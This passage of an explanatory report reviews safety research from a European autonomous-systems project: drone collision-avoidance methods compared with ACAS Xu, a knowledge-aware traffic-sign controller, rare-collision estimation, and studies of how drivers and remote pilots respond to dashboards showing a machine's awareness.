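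Neither new method has a guaranteed limit on risk like those in the project's theory. Predictive control penalizes separations below 3.3 km but doesn't rule them out, and the smallest distance in its simulations was about 2.2 km.

Both methods also depend on honest and reliable communication. The simulated drones in the A* study share their routes instantly. Kordabad and colleagues assume that every aircraft broadcasts its true intentions, and they acknowledge that secure, standardised exchange of this information is still unsolved. The simulations have no wind, climbing or changes of speed. Stroeve and Kroon also tested A* with three drones, which kept a safe separation in all 400 random runs, but crowded airspace would be a much harder test.

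The aircraft in these studies are also very different from the parcel drones that might one day fly across cities. They fly at altitudes they would share with conventional aircraft, and they can't hover. Kordabad and colleagues note that drones that can hover would need a different model, and that drones flying close to the ground would also have to avoid obstacles.

The project's most thorough simulations ran outside its Python framework. NLR wrote separate Java software for A* and ran ACAS Xu in a tool made for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, while the timed version of predictive control ran in MATLAB. The framework was supposed to combine the project's results, but for aviation this seems to have happened only in the small demonstration.

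None of this work describes a flight test. NLR's *Safer drone operations in increasingly congested airspace*, an account of the finished project, mentions simulations and interviews with pilots but no trial with a real drone. It also gives April 2026 as the project's end date, about seven months later than originally planned. Stroeve and Kroon list real-world testing as a step to take after more simulations, including some with people.

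### Cars and partly visible signs

The drone simulations assume that the other object is known to be a drone. A car's cameras often give less certain information, for example when a branch hides half of a traffic sign. *Using Knowledge Awareness to improve Safety of Autonomous Driving* (Calvagna, Ghosh and Soudjani, 2023) presents a controller that can react before it has fully recognised the sign.

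The researchers gave the controller a small knowledge base about European traffic signs, which links features such as colour and shape to types of sign, and signs to actions. One rule is that any sign is a reason to slow down. A car that has detected a sign but can't yet identify it therefore starts to brake, and can determine later whether it must stop. They translated these links into temporal logic and used an existing program to generate the controller from them.

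The simulations compared this controller with two others. The basic controller reacts only to a fully visible sign. The "perception-tree" controller can react to partial information, but only if the details appear in an expected order. In each of 10,000 simulated sequences, a car drove along a road of five cells towards a stop sign.

When the first feature appeared at a random point and another followed in every cell, the basic controller missed the stop in 65% of runs and the knowledge-aware controller never missed it. When the features appeared at random intervals, the basic controller missed about 90% of stops, the perception-tree controller about 80% and the knowledge-aware controller about 50%. In a third test, where the sign became steadily easier to see, both more advanced controllers were clearly safer than the basic one. The knowledge-aware controller also began more of its stops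 early, which makes braking smoother.

Missing half of all stops would be disastrous on a real road, but the test was deliberately hard. The rules apply only once the car has recognised a sign, so if it recognises the sign too late for any controller to stop, it can follow every rule and still miss the stop.

The simulated road has one real sign and no other traffic or obstacles, so the experiment can't show how often the controller would brake for something that only looks like a sign, such as a red advertisement. A controller that reacts to partial evidence is likely to make this mistake more often, and unnecessary braking can cause an accident.

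### Estimating rare collisions and finding dangerous scenarios

A competent automated car should collide so rarely that ordinary simulation hardly ever produces a collision. If the probability is one in a million, seeing one takes a million runs on average. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem for two self-driving cars that change into the same lane. One of the cars combines information from other vehicles into its own picture of the situation.

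The method, sequential Monte Carlo simulation, breaks the path to a collision into levels of increasing severity. In an invented example, the first level might be a gap of less than 20 metres, the second less than 10 metres, and the sixth a collision. The computer starts 1,000 runs and keeps those that reach the first level, perhaps 100. It copies these until there are 1,000 again and continues them with fresh random noise. If one run in ten reaches the next level at every stage, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate requires only 6,000 partial runs.

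Zaker and colleagues use this method instead of importance sampling, a common alternative that makes dangerous disturbances more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the result to compensate. Their method suits a system as complicated as two interacting cars because it doesn't require knowing in advance which disturbances are dangerous. Like the project's proofs, however, the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

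*How unsafe was the scenario?*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Tom Kurian, Nishant Rajesh and colleagues, is about identifying dangerous situations when testing automated vehicles. ISO 21448, a safety standard for such vehicles, covers hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet. One way to find them is to let a computer vary a scenario, for example by changing when another car brakes, and search for the most dangerous version.

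Such a search needs a score that shows which changes make a scenario more dangerous. Recording only whether there was a collision doesn't help much, because nearly all scenarios then get the same score. Kurian and colleagues argue that existing measures don't meet the requirements for this kind of search, and they propose one that reflects how close the automated vehicle came to a collision. This is probably the "new risk metric" that the partners promised in their first-year report.

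The measure should help engineers find near-misses to study or repeat on a test track. It doesn't give the probability of meeting such a situation on the road, so it complements estimates like those of Zaker and colleagues. The search covers only what the engineers allow to vary, so if every simulated pedestrian walks at the same speed, it won't find an accident in which a child suddenly runs.

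## What the studies with people found

The call text had linked trust to how aware a machine seems, and the project's studies with people looked at what the machine should show. Ginevra Castellano's group at Uppsala led the studies, and NLR joined for aviation. Another drone can calculate with the four quantities that a SymAware agent stores, but a driver with two seconds to react can't do much with a probability distribution. An agent's awareness helps a person only if it comes in a form the person can understand quickly and has reason to rely on.

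The studies of drivers and pilots mostly measured trust, which is a person's belief that a system will behave well. Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it. Safety is how rarely people come to harm when they use the system, and researchers measure it by counting collisions, near misses or mistakes. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. A driver who trusts a bad car may look away at the wrong moment, and one who distrusts a good car may grab the wheel and spoil a manoeuvre that would have worked.

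### Drivers design a dashboard

The Uppsala researchers started with a workshop for 11 people, which Ana Tanevska, Arabinda Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Communicating Awareness* (2023). The paper also introduced the project's block design for an agent. According to CORDIS, the design includes interfaces for communicating with people.

The participants imagined sitting in the driver's seat of a self-driving car in two situations, each told in three scenes. On a busy highway, another car cuts in dangerously from the right, and the self-driving car makes an emergency stop. On an empty suburban street, the car slows to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school appears from behind some trees.

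For each scene, the participants chose the highest level of automation they would accept from the first four levels of the car industry's standard scale. At level 0 the person drives, at level 1 they can take their feet off the pedals, at level 2 their hands off the wheel, and at level 3 their eyes off the road, as long as they are ready to take over.

The participants then saw the information the car was using, such as its speed, the objects around it and the traffic rules in force, and came up with two dashboard designs. The first looked like an ordinary satnav, and its supporters wanted the car to alert them only in an emergency. The second showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next, which its supporters considered crucial for trusting the car. Some participants wanted to be able to adjust the amount of information. A group of 11 is too small to show which design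 most drivers would prefer, but it gave the researchers two realistic designs to test.

### The two dashboards compared

In *Information vs situation*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) tested both designs in an online study with 206 licensed drivers. A randomly chosen half saw the minimal dashboard, and the rest saw the detailed one. Everyone viewed both situations as still images with a short narration. After each scene, participants chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over the car, and the researchers converted this choice into a level of automation. Participants also reported their comfort and their trust in the car.

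The detailed dashboard increased trust a little when something unexpected happened. When the car slowed down on the empty street, a randomly chosen driver with the detailed dashboard had about a 61% chance of reporting more trust than a randomly chosen driver from the other group, where ties count as half and 50% would mean no effect. For comfort, the figure was about 64%. The detailed dashboard probably helped because it could show the reason for the slowdown before the school came into view.

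The effect was about as large on the highway when the other car cut in. In the first scene of each situation, before anything had gone wrong, the two groups reported similar trust. Some of the other differences are weak evidence. The results for average comfort are only just statistically significant, and the researchers made more than 20 such comparisons, so one or two significant results could easily be due to chance.

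The situation affected how much control drivers gave the car far more than the dashboard did. The dashboard had almost no effect, except when the car slowed down on the suburban street. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) sorted the same drivers' answers into three states: "normal", "alert" and "takeover". The following shares of drivers in the takeover state are calculated from their percentages.

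| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 (unexpected event) | Scene 3 (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 9% | 37% | 49% |
| Suburb | 2% | 12% | 14% |

On the highway, more drivers took over after the car had braked successfully than at the moment of danger. Trust also kept falling after the car braked. Showing drivers that a car can handle an emergency may therefore do little to reassure them.

Trust in the car was also lower among drivers who disliked the idea of self-driving cars before the test, with a correlation of −0.54. Drivers' own habits, such as speeding or using a phone at the wheel, had little relation to their trust.

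*I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) includes written comments from a few drivers. Most wanted to be able to step in. Several worried more about other drivers than about the car, and one wanted to test the car before trusting it fully. Another took over and complained that 20 km/h was too slow, apparently in the scene where the school comes into view. This driver would probably have sped up, making the street more dangerous.

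Because the researchers assigned the dashboards at random, the study is fairly good evidence that more information can raise stated trust. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour, because nobody was in a moving car, and people who say they would take over may react differently, or too late, in real traffic. The car also made the right decision in both situations, so the study didn't test whether the detailed dashboard would help drivers notice a mistake.

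Tanevska and colleagues acknowledge that more information could also distract drivers. They cite a 2015 driving-simulator study by Koo and colleagues, in which people drove most safely when the car announced both what it was doing and why. The same messages increased their negative feelings, so a designer who had only asked people how they felt might have rejected the safest option.

### A model of the driver

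A car that can predict when its driver will take over could prepare for the handover. Tanevska and colleagues therefore turned the answers into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state. For example, 57 drivers were alert in the first highway scene and 25 of them took over in the second, so the probability of that step in the model is 44%.

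The researchers' figures don't quite support their conclusion that drivers who take over have a 75–100% chance of staying in control at the next step. Between the last two suburban scenes, only 50% stayed in control, or about 12 of 24 drivers. The 75% for the previous suburban step is based on only four people. The conclusion holds better on the highway, where the samples were larger and 83% and then 76% kept control.

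On the highway, a version of the model that took the previous two states into account fitted the data better. The probabilities also changed from one scene to the next, so a car couldn't safely apply one fixed set to a whole journey.

Tanevska and colleagues suggest that cars could adapt to the driver's sex, because men and women differed in how they moved between states. That seems premature, since the differences were barely significant and came from imagined reactions to two situations. The next steps were to check the model with PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models, and then to build it into the project's architecture.

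### Delivery robots

The people around a delivery robot on a pavement are mostly strangers with no dashboard to look at. *Visualizing Confidence in Delivery Robots* (2025), a short conference paper by Ronald Cumbal, Natalia Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, reports two online studies of how such a robot could show them its confidence. The paper is listed on CORDIS, and its topic matches the "uncertainty" that each SymAware agent stores. Online studies can test whether people understand a signal, but not whether they would notice it on a busy street or step out of the robot's way.

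### Two displays for remote pilots

The aviation study is more closely tied to the project's technology. The earlier comparison of the A* route planner with ACAS Xu used only simulated pilots. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) asked nine professional remote pilots what they thought of both systems.

The pilots had 30 to 2,000 hours of drone experience, in military and civil work such as surveillance and power-line inspection. In online interviews of 70 to 90 minutes, they watched videos of the two displays and answered questions. Five saw ACAS Xu first and four saw the route planner first. The interviewers gave them no background on either system.

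Both displays show the pilot's own drone in the middle of a compass, on top of a moving map. With ACAS Xu, yellow bands on the edge of the compass mark headings to avoid, and the pilot picks a heading outside them. The route display shows a complete suggested route as a blue line, with a green block for the heading to take now. It also shows the other drone's route and how close the two will come.

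The videos showed two encounters, one with the drones crossing at 90 degrees and one at 45 degrees. Both drones flew at 120 knots (about 220 km/h) on a collision course. The other drone had right of way and flew straight on.

In the ACAS Xu videos, the pilot's drone turns left and then weaves, as in the earlier simulations. At 90 degrees, it eventually passes 1.9 km in front of the other drone. At 45 degrees, it never gets past and ends up flying alongside. In the route videos, it turns right about a minute earlier, passes 2.4 km behind the other drone and continues to its destination.

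Eight of the nine pilots preferred the route display. The ninth had no preference and said the choice depended on the type of operation. If those eight had chosen at random, the chance of all of them picking the route display would have been 1 in 256. The pilots also agreed more with the drone's turns with the route display. On a scale from 0% (everyone strongly disagrees) to 100% (everyone strongly agrees), their average agreement never fell below 75% for the route display, but fell as low as 42% for the ACAS Xu turns.

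The pilots mostly found both displays clear. With ACAS Xu, they could see which headings to avoid, but many didn't understand how following the bands would get them safely past the other drone. The bands give immediate advice but contain no plan. This distinction is useful for the whole project because people can understand a machine's immediate advice without being shown a plan.

The route display also scored higher for competence, and every pilot who rated the two systems differently on this favored it. It did better on trust and perceived risk too, but the researchers calculated that nine pilots were too few to detect differences of that size reliably. The risk ratings also depended on which system a pilot saw first.

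Only one question had a right answer. After each video, the pilots chose which of six drawings showed the paths the drones had flown. They were right 28 times out of 36 with ACAS Xu and 29 out of 36 with the route display, so they recognised what had happened about equally well with both, even though they greatly preferred one. But the question tests only one part of situational awareness, whether pilots understood what they had just seen. A displayed route should mainly help them anticipate what comes next.

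The videos also give little evidence about which system is safer. The drones kept a safe separation in all of them, so the pilots were comparing a safe but awkward flight with a safe and smooth one. Stroeve and colleagues note that ACAS Xu can work better in other encounters, for example when the drones cross at a larger angle or fly at very different speeds.

Some of the criticism of ACAS Xu was really about the simulated pilot, who always turned to the nearest permitted heading. Several of the real pilots would have turned right early and passed behind the other drone, which ACAS Xu allows, but they couldn't do so in a video. The simulated pilot also responded within one second, whereas people testing an early version of ACAS Xu took about 17 seconds on average, including the time to coordinate with air traffic control.

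Stroeve and colleagues see this disagreement among pilots as a problem for ACAS Xu, because its designers tune the system using a model of how pilots respond. If the display leaves several choices open and pilots choose differently from one another, the model will often be wrong. A single suggested route makes the response easier to predict. This is a good argument as long as the route is sound, but the study included no bad routes, so it can't show whether pilots would reject one.

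The researchers had an interest in the result, since two of them had developed the route planner, and they recruited some of the pilots through contacts at NLR. An 8–0 preference is still hard to dismiss. They recommend next having pilots fly with both systems in a simulator, in many kinds of encounter, which would show how well pilots perform as well as which system they prefer.

Some pilots wanted to see the other drone's speed and the time left until the closest point. One warned of turbulent air when passing behind another aircraft, a risk that the route planner's simulations had left out.

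### The promised guidelines

CORDIS's list of the project's results does not include the promised guidelines on interaction between people and agents. They may exist as an internal report, but the public record contains no SymAware requirements that a carmaker or drone operator could follow.

The closest thing is a set of five general guidelines for robots by Natalia Calvo-Barajas, Alexandros Rouchitsas and a colleague, based on the EU's principles for trustworthy AI. Tanevska and colleagues used it to sort the drivers' written comments:

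- **Security and privacy:** follow data-protection law, collect little data and anonymise it.
- **Trust and transparency:** communicate openly, respond to feedback and make the machine only as human-like as is appropriate.
- **Safety and performance:** protect people's physical and emotional safety.
- **Competency and control:** fit the machine to the task and adjust its autonomy to the context.
- **Positive experience:** respect rights and diversity, and design for use after the novelty has worn off.

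The drivers' comments all fell under the middle three. Nobody mentioned privacy, but this means little because there were few comments and the question was about trust.

Tanevska and colleagues suggest that designers and regulators consider adjusting a car's autonomy to the context, which fits the results of the driver study. Deciding whose view of the context should count is difficult. Drivers trusted the car more in the suburb than on the highway, perhaps because it was going slowly. But cars meet more pedestrians and cyclists in suburbs, and the researchers ask whether drivers underestimate that risk. If they do, a rule based on drivers' trust would give the car more autonomy in suburbs than on highways without fully accounting for the danger to pedestrians and cyclists.
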